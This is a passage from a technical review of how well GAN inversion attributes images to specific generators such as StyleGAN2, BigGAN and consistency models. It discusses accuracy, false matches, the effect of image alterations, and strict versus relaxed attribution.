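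A distance that agrees with human perception can discard useful evidence in this setting. Shrinking an image from 1,024 to 299 pixels on each side leaves less than a tenth of its values, so the distance loses most of the finest detail. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is why JPEG compression had little effect on their results. But fine detail can also help to distinguish a generator's own image from a close copy.

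Features that work for choosing among generators may fail when a threshold must decide whether an image came from one particular generator. In *Single-Model Attribution of Generative Models Through Final-Layer Inversion* (2024), Laszkiewicz, Ricker and colleagues adapted inversion to test one generator at a time, using either pixel differences or Inception features. They tried it on four small GANs for faces and four for bedrooms, all with 64-pixel images. With Inception features, accuracy was between 50% and 53% for seven of the eight generators, hardly better than guessing. With pixel differences, accuracy was above 98% for three of the four face generators, but between 50% and 66% for the bedroom generators.

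An accuracy near 50% can come from a badly placed threshold as well as from overlapping errors, so these figures don't show that Inception features carry no information. The results may differ from Zhang and colleagues' partly because the decision rule changed. Choosing the smallest error compares generators on the same image, while a threshold compares errors across images, some of which are harder to reconstruct than others. The images' small size may also contribute, because enlarging them to 299 pixels adds no detail for the network to use.

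## How accurately does inversion tell generated images from real ones and from each other?

In most published tests, inversion correctly classifies between 86% and 98% of unaltered images. These figures are not directly comparable, because some experiments compare a generator's images with photographs and others compare several generators with each other. A program that picks the best match among three generators can be right 98% of the time and still be unable to identify photographs as real.

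### Five generators against photographs

Wang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison with photographs, using their calibrated error and the outlier threshold described above. Each test used 100 images from one generator and 100 photographs. The photographs came either from the generator's training set or from a part of the same collection not used to train it.

| Generator | Collection | Hits (training photographs) | False matches (training photographs) | Hits (unseen photographs) | False matches (unseen photographs) |
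|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, an early GAN | CIFAR-10 | 96 | 0 | 95 | 0 |
| VAE, an autoencoder | CIFAR-10 | 95 | 0 | 96 | 0 |
| StyleGAN2-ADA | CIFAR-10 | 96 | 2 | 95 | 0 |
| Consistency model | ImageNet | 96 | 24 | 96 | 11 |
| ControlGAN, which draws birds from text | CUB-200-2011 | 95 | 10 | 96 | 8 |

The hit rate hardly varies between generators because each generator's threshold is set using its own images. The rate of false matches depends heavily on the generator. In the six tests on CIFAR-10, inversion mistook 2 of 600 photographs (0.3%) for generated images, compared with 53 of 400 (13%) in the other four tests.

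Where results differed between the two kinds of photograph, the generator matched more of the photographs it was trained on. The difference is clearest for the consistency model, which falsely matched 24 training photographs and 11 of the others. This supports the earlier suspicion that Karras and colleagues made their StyleGAN2 experiment harder by using training photographs.

The default reference model of Wang and colleagues is itself a consistency model trained on ImageNet. If they had used it when testing the consistency model, they would have divided each error by itself and obtained about 1 for every image. They must have used another reference or none, but they don't report which, so it is unclear how much of the consistency model's 24% is due to the model and how much to the calibration.

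Inversion worked very well on StyleGAN2-ADA, but the images were only 32 pixels wide. Such an image has 3,072 colour values, or six for each number in the latent code if the code has the usual 512. A 1,024-pixel face has 6,144 for each. The generator's possible outputs are therefore much less sparse among all possible 32-pixel images, which should make it easier to match an image the generator didn't make. But fine texture matters less at this size, and a search may find the code more easily. The test gives little evidence about which effect would be stronger at full size.

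The five generators in the table do not include BigGAN. The closest substitute is the consistency model, which was also trained on ImageNet and had the most false matches. The only indication of BigGAN's own error rate is the rough estimate above of about four in ten, based on the averages that Wang and Ponce published.

### Comparing facial landmarks

A face that StyleGAN2 cannot reproduce often comes back with its features slightly moved. The jaw is narrower, say, or an eyebrow sits higher. Pasquini, Laiti and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Synthetic Faces through GAN Inversion and Biometric Traits Analysis*, used these shifts as their measure of reconstruction error. They processed each image as follows:

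1. They located the square around the face, blurred everything outside it and, where necessary, resized it to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels.
2. They inverted the result with NVIDIA's projection program at its default settings, which took about 90 seconds per image.
3. A landmark detector marked 68 points in the image and in its reconstruction, along the jaw, eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth.
4. For each point, they recorded how far it had moved horizontally and vertically. This gave 136 numbers per image.
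5. A support vector machine, a standard classifier that looks for a boundary between two groups of examples, decided from these numbers whether the face was generated.

The experiment used 400 StyleGAN2 faces and about 400 photographs from each of five collections. The classifier was trained on 80% of the images and tested on the remaining 20%. For comparison, another classifier was trained on the differences between 512 features from FaceNet, a face recognition network. The last column gives the AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen generated face a higher "generated" score than a randomly chosen photograph. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

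| Photographs | Accuracy, FaceNet features | Accuracy, landmarks | AUC, landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ | 81.9% | 88.8% | 0.95 |
| CelebA | 88.6% | 89.9% | 0.96 |
| CelebA-HQ | 86.8% | 89.3% | 0.96 |
| LFW | 79.4% | 95.0% | 0.98 |
| Caltech | 85.6% | 90.6% | 0.96 |
| All five together | 78.1% | 88.8% | 0.95 |

Accuracy with landmarks was above 88% for every collection. It fell to 87.5% on FFHQ and Caltech with a shorter version that recorded only the distance each point had moved. The jawline, eyes and eyebrows separated the groups better than the nose and mouth, and using all the points together worked best.

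The FFHQ result deserves the most weight. StyleGAN2 was trained on FFHQ, so these photographs have the same framing and quality as the generated faces, and the classifier must rely almost entirely on the reconstruction. The other collections differ from the generated faces in ways unrelated to being real. For example, LFW images are 250 pixels wide, and the program had to enlarge them. If StyleGAN2 reconstructs enlarged or differently framed faces less well, that partly explains the higher accuracy on LFW. The Caltech photographs show only 27 people, so the same person may appear in both the training and the test images.

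The FFHQ test is also small. The classifier got 18 of the 160 images wrong, which is compatible with a true accuracy of about 83% to 93%.

Blurring the background may have reduced accuracy somewhat. A StyleGAN2 face with a blurred background is no longer an image that StyleGAN2 would make, so the search cannot reach an error of zero even if it works perfectly. The blur also removes the backgrounds of photographs, which StyleGAN2 often reproduces with visible errors. Pasquini and colleagues wanted the comparison to depend on the face. An advantage of landmarks is that a person can check them by eye.

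### Newer tests on StyleGAN2 faces

A plain LPIPS distance can do at least as well as landmarks. In *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World*, Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues (2024) used the search method of Karras and colleagues to invert 500 FFHQ photographs and 500 StyleGAN2 faces from thispersondoesnotexist.com. They had first uploaded every image to Twitter as a profile picture and downloaded it again, so the same processing had altered both groups.

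The AUC was 0.97, compared with 0.95 for landmarks on FFHQ. The two studies used different images, so the small difference may not mean anything. The AUC also measures the separability λ from the weakened theorem. A value of 0.97 means that in 97% of pairs of a photograph and a generated face, the photograph had the larger error.

An AUC of 0.97 still leaves many errors at any single threshold. If the distances in both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, the best threshold would classify about 91% of the images correctly. Ricker and colleagues got better results from one human annotator, who saw each image next to its reconstruction, along with the LPIPS distance and the MSE. After practising on 900 of the images, the annotator classified 99 of the remaining 100 correctly.

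The test was small and involved only one person, but the result makes sense. LPIPS distance averages over the whole picture, whereas a person can notice that the reconstruction has a different ear or that a street sign has become a smear. Ricker and colleagues expect ordinary profile pictures to be even easier to tell from generated ones, because most look less like StyleGAN2's output than FFHQ photographs do. They used inversion only on faces whose eyes, nose and mouth were in the usual StyleGAN2 positions.

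Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Discrepancy Learning*, asked more broadly whether any GAN or any diffusion model had made a given face. They reconstructed each face twice, once with the original StyleGAN and once with a diffusion model. They then gave the image and both reconstructions to a classifier that labelled the image "real", "GAN" or "diffusion". They trained the classifier on 10,000 images of each kind, and all the GAN images came from StyleGAN. They tested it on 1,000 images of each type, all 256 pixels wide.

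The classifier recognised 91.4% of StyleGAN2 faces as GAN-generated, although it was not trained on any. It also recognised 99.9% of the photographs as real. A similar classifier given only the image got 36.4% of the StyleGAN2 faces right, so the reconstructions seem to help a great deal with an unfamiliar generator. Average accuracy over all types of image was 72.8% with only the GAN reconstruction and 81.6% with both reconstructions.

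However, the method does not test whether an image is in a generator's range. An encoder finds a StyleGAN code for the image but also adds features to adjust details, and a StyleGAN2 face has no exact code in StyleGAN. The classifier learns what typically changes during reconstruction, so it may fail when a new generator's images change in a different way. It recognised only 25.5% of faces from VQGAN, another GAN. The training and test faces were all Asian, and average accuracy fell to 62.9% on a second data set with mostly Western faces.

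### How often a match is right

Accuracy on equal numbers of generated and real images can make a test look far more reliable than it is in use. If 100 of 10,000 suspect images came from the model, then at the rates for StyleGAN2-ADA and its training photographs, the test would match 96 of those 100 but also 198 of the other 9,900, so only 33% of its matches would be right.

At the consistency model's false match rate of 24%, 2,376 matches are false and about 4% of all matches are correct. This is hard to tell from the accuracies of the two tests, which are 97% and 86%.

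StyleGAN2-ADA had no false matches among 100 unseen photographs, but with so small a sample the actual false-match rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, if one image in 100 came from the model, only 24% of matches would be correct.

The share of generated images among real-world pictures can be much lower than one in 100. Ricker and colleagues collected 14,989,385 Twitter profile pictures in March 2023 and classified 7,723 as generated, or 0.052%. They looked mainly for StyleGAN2 faces, so the share of all generated pictures may have been higher. The following table shows how often a match would be right at this share and at two others:

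| Hits | False matches | 1 in 2 from the model | 1 in 100 | 0.052% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 2% | 98% | 33% | 2.4% |
| 95% | 3% (upper limit for 0 in 100) | 97% | 24% | 1.6% |
| 96% | 24% | 80% | 4% | 0.2% |

Even these figures are uncertain because the samples are small. Two false matches in 100 are compatible with an underlying false-match rate between about 0.2% and 7%. If one image in 100 came from the model, the share of matches that are correct could therefore be anywhere from 12% to 80%.

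At the Twitter share, the false match rate must be below about 0.05% for at least half of the matches to be right. To show that with 95% confidence, an analyst would have to test 6,000 photographs without a false match. Wang and colleagues needed 55 seconds per image for StyleGAN2-ADA at 32 pixels, so testing 6,000 would take about four days on their hardware. That is feasible, but none of these studies tested that many photographs.

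A remedy that takes less computation is to use inversion only on images that are already suspicious. Inverting all 15 million profile pictures at 90 seconds each would have taken one graphics card 43 years. Ricker and colleagues instead used a fast classifier, then inspected by hand the 1,000 highest-scoring faces from a tenth of the pictures, with inversion as an aid. They labelled 725 as generated and 185 as real, and were unsure about 90, so 80% of the 910 they could label were generated. If inversion matched 96% of the generated images in such a group and 2% of the real ones, more than 99% of its matches would be correct.

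This figure is probably too optimistic, since photographs that the classifier wrongly flags as generated may also be unusually easy for StyleGAN2 to reproduce. The 910 labels cannot be used to test inversion either, because they partly depend on it. Still, based on the arithmetic, inversion is better suited to being a second check than to searching through millions of pictures.

### One generator's images against another's

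Wang and colleagues also used their threshold to reject images from other generators, testing it on ten pairs of generators with the same training data but different architectures. StyleGAN2-ADA again had few false matches, with 2 of 100 images from DCGAN and 1 of 100 from the VAE. Other generators had more. StyleGAN-XL falsely matched 10 of 100 images from the consistency model, and the consistency model falsely matched 8 of 100 from StyleGAN-XL. Two text-to-image GANs trained on birds had 14 and 17 false matches.

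The test rarely mistook photographs or other generators' images for the output of a CIFAR-10 generator, but for the remaining generators it made this mistake with about one in eight such images. On average across the paper's main tests, it recognized about 96% of a generator's own images and wrongly accepted 5% to 6% of other images. These averages don't show the difference between generators.

The remaining studies in this group use closed sets. In their digit experiments, Albright and McCloskey tested 500 digits from each of the two networks. They repeated every experiment five times with new networks and computed the AUC from their score S.

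Attribution was almost perfect in the experiment with odd and even digits. It was worse and more variable when both networks had learned the same digits in a different order, though it was still good every time. In two of the failures the paper shows, the networks produced nearly identical copies with nearly equal errors. More restarts would not help with this kind of mistake, because the search is not stuck and the wrong network can make almost the same digit.

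The search was the main problem with faces. Albright and McCloskey tested 500 faces, each 128 pixels wide, from each of three GANs trained on the same collection of celebrity photographs. They correctly attributed every SAGAN and SNGAN face and 95% of the ProGAN faces, making 25 errors in 1,500 attributions.

Zhang and colleagues worked at full size, with 2,000 faces of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels from each of three generators. Guessing would give 33% accuracy, and they reached 97.62%. The errors were very unevenly distributed:

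| True generator | Training photographs | Wrong attributions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | CelebA-HQ | 1 of 2,000 | 0.05% |
| StyleGAN | FFHQ | 120 of 2,000 | 6.0% |
| StyleGAN2 | FFHQ | 22 of 2,000 | 1.1% |

StyleGAN had more than five times as many errors as StyleGAN2. This agrees with Karras and colleagues' finding that StyleGAN is harder to invert, though the two teams used different searches and distances.

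ProGAN was the only source of errors in Albright and McCloskey's study but caused almost none in the later one. The two versions of ProGAN produce images of different sizes, and the searches also differed, but the choice of other candidates may matter just as much. In the later study, ProGAN was the only candidate trained on CelebA-HQ, and the other two may have reconstructed its faces poorly. Even a mediocre reconstruction by ProGAN would then have had the smallest error. Adding or removing a candidate can therefore change the accuracy measured on a closed set.

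All the StyleGAN and StyleGAN2 faces also had a truncation of ψ = 0.7, which keeps them fairly close to the average face. More unusual faces could be harder to invert.

### Do people pick the same generator?

Zhang and colleagues ran their user study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and the majority vote mostly agreed with the algorithm. Participants saw each face with three rows of reconstructions, one per generator. About one round in twenty was a trap in which one row contained exact copies of the face. The researchers recruited 122 people and discarded the answers of 11 who got 80% or fewer of the traps right.

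The other 111 chose the correct generator in 89.81% of cases on average.

The algorithm made only two mistakes on the 631 faces in the earlier comparison. At its overall error rate of 2.38%, it would have made about 15, so those faces were probably easier than the full set. Two mistakes are also too few to show much about whether people could catch the algorithm's errors.

The annotator on Ricker's team judged a single reconstruction and could reject it, which is closer to an analyst's work than choosing among three generators.

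### Generators that are nearly the same

Anyone can download StyleGAN2 and train it a little further, which creates a new generator very similar to the old one. Zhang and colleagues made three such versions of each of their three GANs, using 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000 additional training images. The largest amount is only 2% of the 25 million images that StyleGAN2 processed in its original training. With the three originals, this made 12 candidates.

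The program attributed 1,091 of 1,200 images (90.9%) to the right generator, compared with the 8% expected from guessing. Even a short period of further training evidently changes the range of images a generator can produce enough for inversion to detect, at least when the images are unaltered. The error rate was still almost four times as high as with the three unrelated generators.

Wang and colleagues varied the training data instead. They trained one DCGAN on all of CIFAR-10 and others on random parts of it, then tested whether the first would match images from the others. Accuracy was between 96.0% and 98.5%, even when the two training sets overlapped by 90%. The images were again 32 pixels wide.

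Two generators can also share their architecture and all their training data and differ only in their random starting weights. Laszkiewicz and colleagues tested such generators, using small GANs for 64-pixel images and a method that inverts only the last layer. In one of these GANs, that layer turns 262,144 values into an image of 12,288 values, so infinitely many inputs reproduce any given image exactly. The method picks one close to the average input that the layer receives in normal use. A separate detector, trained on images from the generator and on photographs, then tests whether this input is typical.

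This test uses the recovered input as evidence, rather than the reconstruction error. The search over one layer is convex, like the single bowl in the two-pixel example, so it cannot get stuck in a local minimum and needs no restarts. The whole procedure took about 26 minutes for 1,000 faces, compared with about 300 minutes for inverting the full generator.

Accuracy in telling a generator's images from those of GANs of other designs was above 97% for all eight generators tested, including the bedroom generators on which full inversion had done little better than guessing. When the other images came from copies of the same generator with different starting weights, accuracy was still above 97% for five of the eight, but only 70% for the weakest.

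StyleGAN2 sends the output of several layers directly into the final image, which complicates this method so much that Laszkiewicz and colleagues did not apply it there. They instead used two methods that don't involve inversion. One detects a noise pattern that the generator leaves in its images, and the other analyzes the frequencies in an image. Both distinguished StyleGAN2 faces from FFHQ photographs and from the images of three newer face generators with more than 99% accuracy. Inversion is therefore not the most accurate test for unaltered StyleGAN2 faces, but it has the advantage of producing a reconstruction that an analyst can show to someone else.

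Zhang and colleagues also removed the true generator from the candidates and found that in 98% of cases their program chose another generator with the same architecture. That match may give an investigator a useful lead, but it is false if the case is about one particular network.

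## When does inversion give the wrong answer?

Inversion usually misses a generated image because the search gets stuck or because someone altered the image afterwards. It usually gives a false match because the search has too much freedom or because the true source is not among the candidates.

### Failed searches

Albright and McCloskey show three of the failed ProGAN searches described earlier. The background is wrong in the first reconstruction, the face in the second, and the whole image in the third.

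The program outputs only the name of a generator, so an analyst has to compare the reconstructions with the examined image to detect this. If a reconstruction is visibly poor, it makes more sense to search again from new starting points than to accept the least bad one.

With only one candidate, a poor copy may mean either that the search failed or that the image came from elsewhere, so the analyst needs to know how often the search fails on the generator's own images. Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2019) measured that failure rate for several face generators in *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery*. They counted a search as successful if its MSE was below 0.1. Most photographs also met this lenient limit, so it shows whether the search worked but not where the image came from.

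For one GAN, a single search succeeded on 67% of the generator's own images, and at least one of ten searches succeeded on 96%. If every search had an independent 67% chance of success, all ten would fail for only about one image in 65,000. The remaining 4% must therefore be much harder to invert than the rest, which supports the earlier explanation of why extra restarts eventually stop helping.

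For some generators the search hardly works. Webster and colleagues trained a ProGAN on photographs of bedrooms and could not exactly recover any of its images. They suspect that its latent space has many local minima. For a DCGAN trained on bedrooms, they report a median error of 0.0703 for generated images, 0.0706 for training photographs and 0.0710 for other photographs, too close for any threshold to separate the groups. A DCGAN trained on photographs of towers had a median error of 0.015 for its own images and about 0.08 for photographs, so whether inversion works can depend on the subject of the training photographs.

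If many searches fail on the generated images that an analyst uses to set the threshold, a large error on the questioned image is weak evidence about its origin.

### Compression, cropping and mirroring

Websites often compress images, and users often crop or flip them, before anyone examines them. Zhang and colleagues applied such changes to faces from ProGAN, StyleGAN and StyleGAN2 and counted how often the smallest error pointed to the wrong generator, compared with 67% of the time for guessing.

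| Alteration | Errors, 3 searches per generator | Errors, 10 searches per generator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.38% | – |
| JPEG compression, four settings | 4.0% to 4.6% | – |
| Slight blur | 5% | 2.3% |
| Rotation by up to 5 degrees | 5.7% | 3% |
| Enlarging the central 90% | 10.3% | 5.7% |
| Random noise | 12.3% | 9% |
| Cropping by up to 10% in each direction | 14.3% | 9.7% |
| Mirroring | 25.3% | 23% |

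The percentages for altered images are all consistent with a sample of about 300 images. With a sample that size, a measured error rate of 4% is compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 7%, so JPEG compression may have had almost no effect. The error rate also didn't rise steadily as compression got stronger.

Using ten searches instead of three removed about a third of the errors from cropping and nearly half of those from enlarging. In the corrected cases, the true generator could evidently still make a better match than its rivals, but three searches had not found that match. But about nine-tenths of the errors from mirroring remained after ten searches.

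Cropping and enlarging move the eyes and mouth away from where a face generator normally puts them. Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019) show in *Image2StyleGAN* that the original StyleGAN is sensitive to position. They copied photographs by searching W+ and measured the remaining difference in pixels and network features. This loss averaged 0.309 for ordinary aligned faces but was 0.782 for a face they had moved 140 pixels to the right, even though W+ makes copying easier.

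Mirroring keeps a centred face in the centre, but the mirrored image may still be outside the generator's range. For example, the two-pixel generator from earlier, G(z) = (z, 2z), can make the image (1, 2) exactly. Mirroring swaps the pixels to give (2, 1), and the closest image the generator can make to that has a squared error of 1.8. Photos of real faces are also asymmetric, because of the hair parting, the lighting and often a slight turn of the head. A generator may be able to make similar faces facing the other way, but its training doesn't require it to make an exact mirror image of every face. Zhang and colleagues attributed the errors to GANs being unable to reconstruct asymmetric faces, and saw the effect most clearly with StyleGAN.

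The remedy for mirroring is to test both the image and its mirror image and keep the smaller error. If someone mirrored a generated image, mirroring it again restores the original, which is in the generator's range. This doubles the computation. With a fixed threshold, it can also raise the false match rate, at most doubling it, because each photograph has two chances to match.

A crop is harder to undo because the missing pixels are gone. If the analyst knows how someone altered the image, the search can apply the same alteration to every generated image before comparing them:

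ẑ = the z for which d(φ(G(z)), x) is smallest

Here φ is the alteration, such as cropping. Webster and colleagues used this approach to fill in missing parts of photographs and to enlarge very small ones. Their searches converged about as well as they did without an alteration.

A match becomes weaker evidence as more of the image disappears. The strongest alteration tested shrank a face from 1,024 × 1,024 pixels to 16 × 16, which leaves 768 colour values to match with 512 adjustable numbers. The searches reproduced the pose of photographed people but changed their identity, so a close match at this size would not show that the generator made the original.

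### JPEG compression and fixed thresholds

Albright and McCloskey found a clearer effect of compression than Zhang and colleagues did. They used two networks trained on the same handwritten digits in different orders, which was already one of their harder pairs. They saved the same test digits losslessly and as JPEGs of decreasing quality, then plotted how well the score S separated the two sources. Because the networks and digits stayed the same, compression alone explains the differences between the curves.

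Performance fell gradually as the quality setting was lowered, and was still clearly better than guessing at 50 out of 100. The method compares pixels at full size, without the shrinking that probably protected Zhang and colleagues' results.

Compression affects a test with a fixed threshold more than one that compares generators. Suppose two generators reconstruct an image with errors of 0.002 and 0.018, and compression adds about 0.008 to both. The errors become 0.010 and 0.026, so the first generator's error is still lower, although S falls from 0.8 to 0.44. But the image, which passed a threshold of 0.005 before compression, now fails it. The analyst can avoid this by compressing the generator's own images in the same way before setting the threshold.

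Wang and colleagues tested a photo filter on images from a DCGAN that makes 32-pixel pictures. Their test still recognised 96 of 100 generated images but falsely matched 15 of 100 others. Without the filter, it had made no false matches with photographs. This is odd because changing the colours of a generated image should take it out of the generator's range and cause misses rather than false matches. They may have set the threshold using filtered images, which have larger errors, and the looser threshold may have let other images through. If so, the test would miss more images when the analyst doesn't know about the filter.

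People who deliberately alter an image to avoid a match can also defeat the test.

### Cats and cars from a face generator

The clearest examples of false matches come from searches in W+. Abdal and colleagues used a StyleGAN trained only on faces to copy 25 pictures of faces, cats, dogs, cars and paintings. Each copy took 5,000 updates and up to seven minutes. The copies of cats, dogs, cars and paintings were recognisable and fairly good, though slightly worse than those of faces.

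When Abdal and colleagues searched W, they did not get reasonable copies. They think that in W+ the early layers still form something like a face and the later layers paint over it. They found support for this when they blended the codes of two non-face pictures and outlines of human faces appeared in the intermediate images.

The recovered codes also show that something is wrong. This table gives the average loss and the average distance of the code from that of the average face, for searches that started at the average face:

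| Picture | Loss | Distance from the average face |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.309 | 30.7 |
| Cats | 0.752 | 70.9 |
| Dogs | 0.922 | 74.8 |
| Cars | 1.390 | 82.5 |
| Paintings | 3.530 | 103.6 |

An analyst could reject matches whose codes lie unusually far from the average. This would rule out a picture of a cat, although it is already obvious that a face generator would not normally produce one. A photograph of a face is harder to rule out because its code is much closer to the average and the copy may be very good. Abdal and colleagues describe their copy of a photograph of Barack Obama as faithful, apart from slight smoothing and some missing detail. They did not measure the distances for generated faces, so it is unclear whether this check could separate generated faces from photographed ones.

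### Copies from an untrained generator

In *Generator Reversal*, Kilcher, Lucchi and Hofmann (2017) ran the experiment mentioned earlier, in which generators with random weights copied real images. The outline was recognisable after five updates, and the average error was soon low on all three image collections they tried.

The error can fall during the search even with an untrained generator, which can't be the source of any real image, so a falling error doesn't show that a generator made the image. Albright and McCloskey draw the same conclusion. The analyst has to compare the final error with errors from other generators or from known photographs.

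The danger is probably smaller for large generators than this result suggests. Kilcher and colleagues worked with images no more than 64 pixels wide and latent codes of 200 numbers. A 32-pixel-wide colour image has only about 15 pixel values per latent number, compared with 6,144 for a full-size StyleGAN face. When Abdal and colleagues gave StyleGAN random weights, they did not get good copies, even in W+.

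### Can StyleGAN output any image?

Zhang and colleagues argue that StyleGAN can produce any image at all if someone controls the inputs to its last layer. In their description, such a layer first adds noise to the features x that it receives:

x̄ = ReLU(x + B · w_B)

B is the noise map, w_B is a learned weight, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The layer then normalises the result and applies the style:

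output = A_γ · (x̄ − μ)/σ + A_β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of x̄. The multiplier A_γ and the added term A_β make up the style, which the network normally computes from w. If someone sets A_γ to zero, the first term vanishes and the output equals A_β, which they can set to any image. They can also leave the style unchanged and solve the equations for the noise map B that produces the image they want.

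If this is right, someone could take any picture, construct inputs that make a developer's network output it, and blame the developer. Even a perfect search would not expose the false accusation, because the reconstruction error would be zero.

The argument is too strong for StyleGAN as its developers built it. A_β contains one number per feature channel, applied equally at every position, so setting A_γ to zero gives an image of one flat colour. The noise varies with position, but each map has only one value per pixel, and a colour image needs three. All the noise maps and a W+ code together contain about 2.8 million numbers, fewer than the 3.1 million values in the image, so by the earlier argument about dimensions, StyleGAN can't reproduce most images exactly.

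But a false match requires only a close copy, and freely chosen noise maps could reproduce much of a photograph's pattern of light and dark. The practical warning therefore holds even though the algebra isn't quite right.

### Restricting the search

Restricting the search to inputs that the generator would plausibly receive in normal use addresses both problems. For StyleGAN2, this means searching W instead of W+ and either fixing the noise maps or penalising any structure in them. For BigGAN, it means searching z and the real classes instead of the outputs of the first dense layer.

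Restricting inversion to W instead of W+ makes copies of photographs less accurate. Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Transforming the Latent Space of StyleGAN for Real Face Editing*, inverted 400 face images at 256 pixels with StyleGAN2's projection method. The average LPIPS distance was 0.208 in W and 0.086 in W+, and the MSE was 0.078 in W and 0.022 in W+.

*Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images* (2021) reports a smaller gap for 1,000 celebrity photographs, with an LPIPS distance of 0.40 in W and 0.34 in W+. The MSE was 0.08 in W and 0.043 in W+. The two experiments used different photographs and differently trained generators, so the size of the gap appears to depend on the setup.

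These larger errors help a test of origin as long as the errors for generated images stay small. An image that StyleGAN2 made from a single w has an exact code in W, so restricting the search to W shouldn't raise its error much if the search works. Neither study inverted generated images to check this.

The restriction can cause misses when the coarse and fine layers received different vectors, either because of the partial truncation described earlier or because a user combined two faces. An analyst who suspects this could allow two vectors, which would cover the common cases with far less freedom than the 18 vectors of W+.

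*Pivotal Tuning* adjusted the network's weights for each photograph and produced copies with an LPIPS distance of 0.09 and an MSE of 0.014. These copies are no evidence about the original network because they come from a new one, as with the fine-tuned BigGAN described earlier.

### When the true source is missing

Restricting the search to a list of generators does not help if the true generator is not on the list and the test has no threshold. When Zhang and colleagues removed the true generator from their set of 12 related generators, the program chose another with the same architecture in 98% of cases.

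Removing the true source left 11 candidates, three of them close relatives of it. A random pick would have been one of those three 27% of the time. Inversion picks the relatives because a little extra training only slightly changes which images a generator can make, so they can still closely copy the missing generator's images.

All 1,200 of these attributions were to the wrong network, although 98% were to the right design. In practice, this could happen when someone downloads StyleGAN2, trains it further on private pictures and publishes the images it generates. A test that includes only the public version would probably attribute the images to that version.

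A small gap between the lowest errors may indicate that the true source is missing from the candidates. If the true source is present, its error should be well below the others, but several generators related to a missing source may have similar errors, which would put Albright and McCloskey's score S close to zero. None of these studies tested whether this check works, and near-ties also occur when the true source is present alongside a closely related generator.

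A threshold on the error lets the test reject every candidate generator. Wang and colleagues tried theirs on two consistency models with the same architecture, one trained on ImageNet and the other on LSUN, a collection of scenes and objects. The test falsely matched 13 of 100 images from the LSUN model to the ImageNet model, and 6 of 100 images from the ImageNet model to the LSUN model. These errors are much rarer than when the rule has to name a generator, but the two models were also less closely related than a generator and its retrained copy.

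### Do training photographs reconstruct better?

A generator might memorise some of its training photographs. Those photographs would then be in its range, so even a perfect search would match them. If this were common, tests would produce the most false matches on training photographs.

Webster and colleagues looked for memorisation by comparing the errors of training photographs with those of photographs that the generator had never seen. They trained three GANs on 26,000 celebrity faces each. For comparison, they used GLO (generative latent optimisation), a method that involves no discriminator. GLO assigns each training photograph a fixed random code and trains the generator to reproduce the photograph from it, which encourages memorisation. The table gives the median squared errors:

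| Generator | Number of training photographs | Its own images | Training photographs | Unseen photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 26,000 | 0.0037 | 0.0495 | 0.0504 |
| GAN with residual layers | 26,000 | 0.0177 | 0.0340 | 0.0343 |
| ProGAN | 26,000 | 0.0178 | 0.0331 | 0.0339 |
| GLO | 128 | 0.00005 | 0.0010 | 0.0330 |
| GLO | 1,024 | 0.0013 | 0.0020 | 0.0081 |
| GLO | 8,192 | 0.0010 | 0.0030 | 0.0036 |
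| GLO | 26,000 | 0.0004 | 0.0043 | 0.0044 |

The GANs' errors on training and unseen photographs differed by only 1% to 2%, and a statistical test found no evidence that the two groups differed. GLO trained on 128 photographs reproduced them 33 times as accurately as unseen ones. This difference shrank as the training set grew and was no longer detectable at 26,000 photographs.

False matches are most likely with the GLO model trained on 1,024 photographs. The median error for those photographs is only about one and a half times the median for images the model generated, so a threshold that accepts most generated images would probably accept many of the photographs too.

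StyleGAN2's face generator learned from 70,000 photographs, and BigGAN learned from an even larger collection. Webster and colleagues tested neither, but the pattern suggests widespread memorisation is unlikely. The consistency model that Wang and colleagues tested did match more training photographs than unseen ones, but it isn't a GAN.

Comparing whole groups can't rule out that a generator memorised a few individual photographs, perhaps ones that appear many times in the training data. Webster and colleagues note that a GAN trained on pictures of towers produced recognisable images of the Eiffel Tower, although it showed no general sign of memorisation. A small error is therefore less surprising for a photograph of a famous building than for one of an unknown person.

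### Photographs that a generator has redrawn

Inversion can also give a correct answer that people misunderstand. Suppose someone projects a photograph of a real person into StyleGAN2 and publishes the reconstruction. The generator made the published image, so inversion should reproduce it closely. But the image still shows a real person, perhaps at a real event.

Editing portraits is a normal use of inversion. Photo editors project a portrait, change its code to add a smile or make the person look older, and generate a new picture that can still closely resemble the original person. *Pivotal Tuning* used a face recognition network to measure the similarity between photographs and their reconstructions, and reported scores of 0.80 for W and 0.85 for W+, where higher is more similar. A match therefore doesn't show that the person in the picture is invented.

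If someone edited a generated image in the W+ latent space, the published version has an exact code in W+ but probably not in W. Searching only W helps to avoid false matches with photographs, but it may miss this image even though the generator made it.

Even a search in the right space may not find the exact code. Abdal and colleagues projected an image, then projected the reconstruction, and so on for seven rounds. After the first round, StyleGAN had generated every image they projected, so a perfect copy was possible, yet the images slowly lost detail. They think this is because the search converges slowly near local minima. An analyst should therefore expect a small remaining error for redrawn photographs, as for other generated images.

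If someone can find the original photograph, it should still have a clearly larger error than the redrawn version. Testing both files would show which one came from the generator.

### Strict and relaxed attribution

How much these errors matter depends on what someone wants to do with the result. Zhang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attribution:

- *Strict attribution* links an image to a generator only if that exact network produced that exact image. The smallest change to the image or to the network's weights should make the test fail. The aim is to avoid false matches.
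- *Relaxed attribution* should still succeed after someone has changed the image a little, for example by compressing it. The aim is to avoid misses, and the user has to define how large a change is acceptable.

A court would need strict attribution to hold a developer liable. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an offender who retrains a public generator to produce illegal material, for which the original developers should not be liable. Relaxed attribution suits an investigator looking for leads, or a copyright owner whose pictures have passed through several websites.

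Inversion can only test for an approximate match. Searches rarely reach an error of exactly zero, even for images the generator made, so any usable threshold has to accept small errors. It will therefore also accept some images from retrained copies of the generator and some photographs that are unusually easy to reconstruct.

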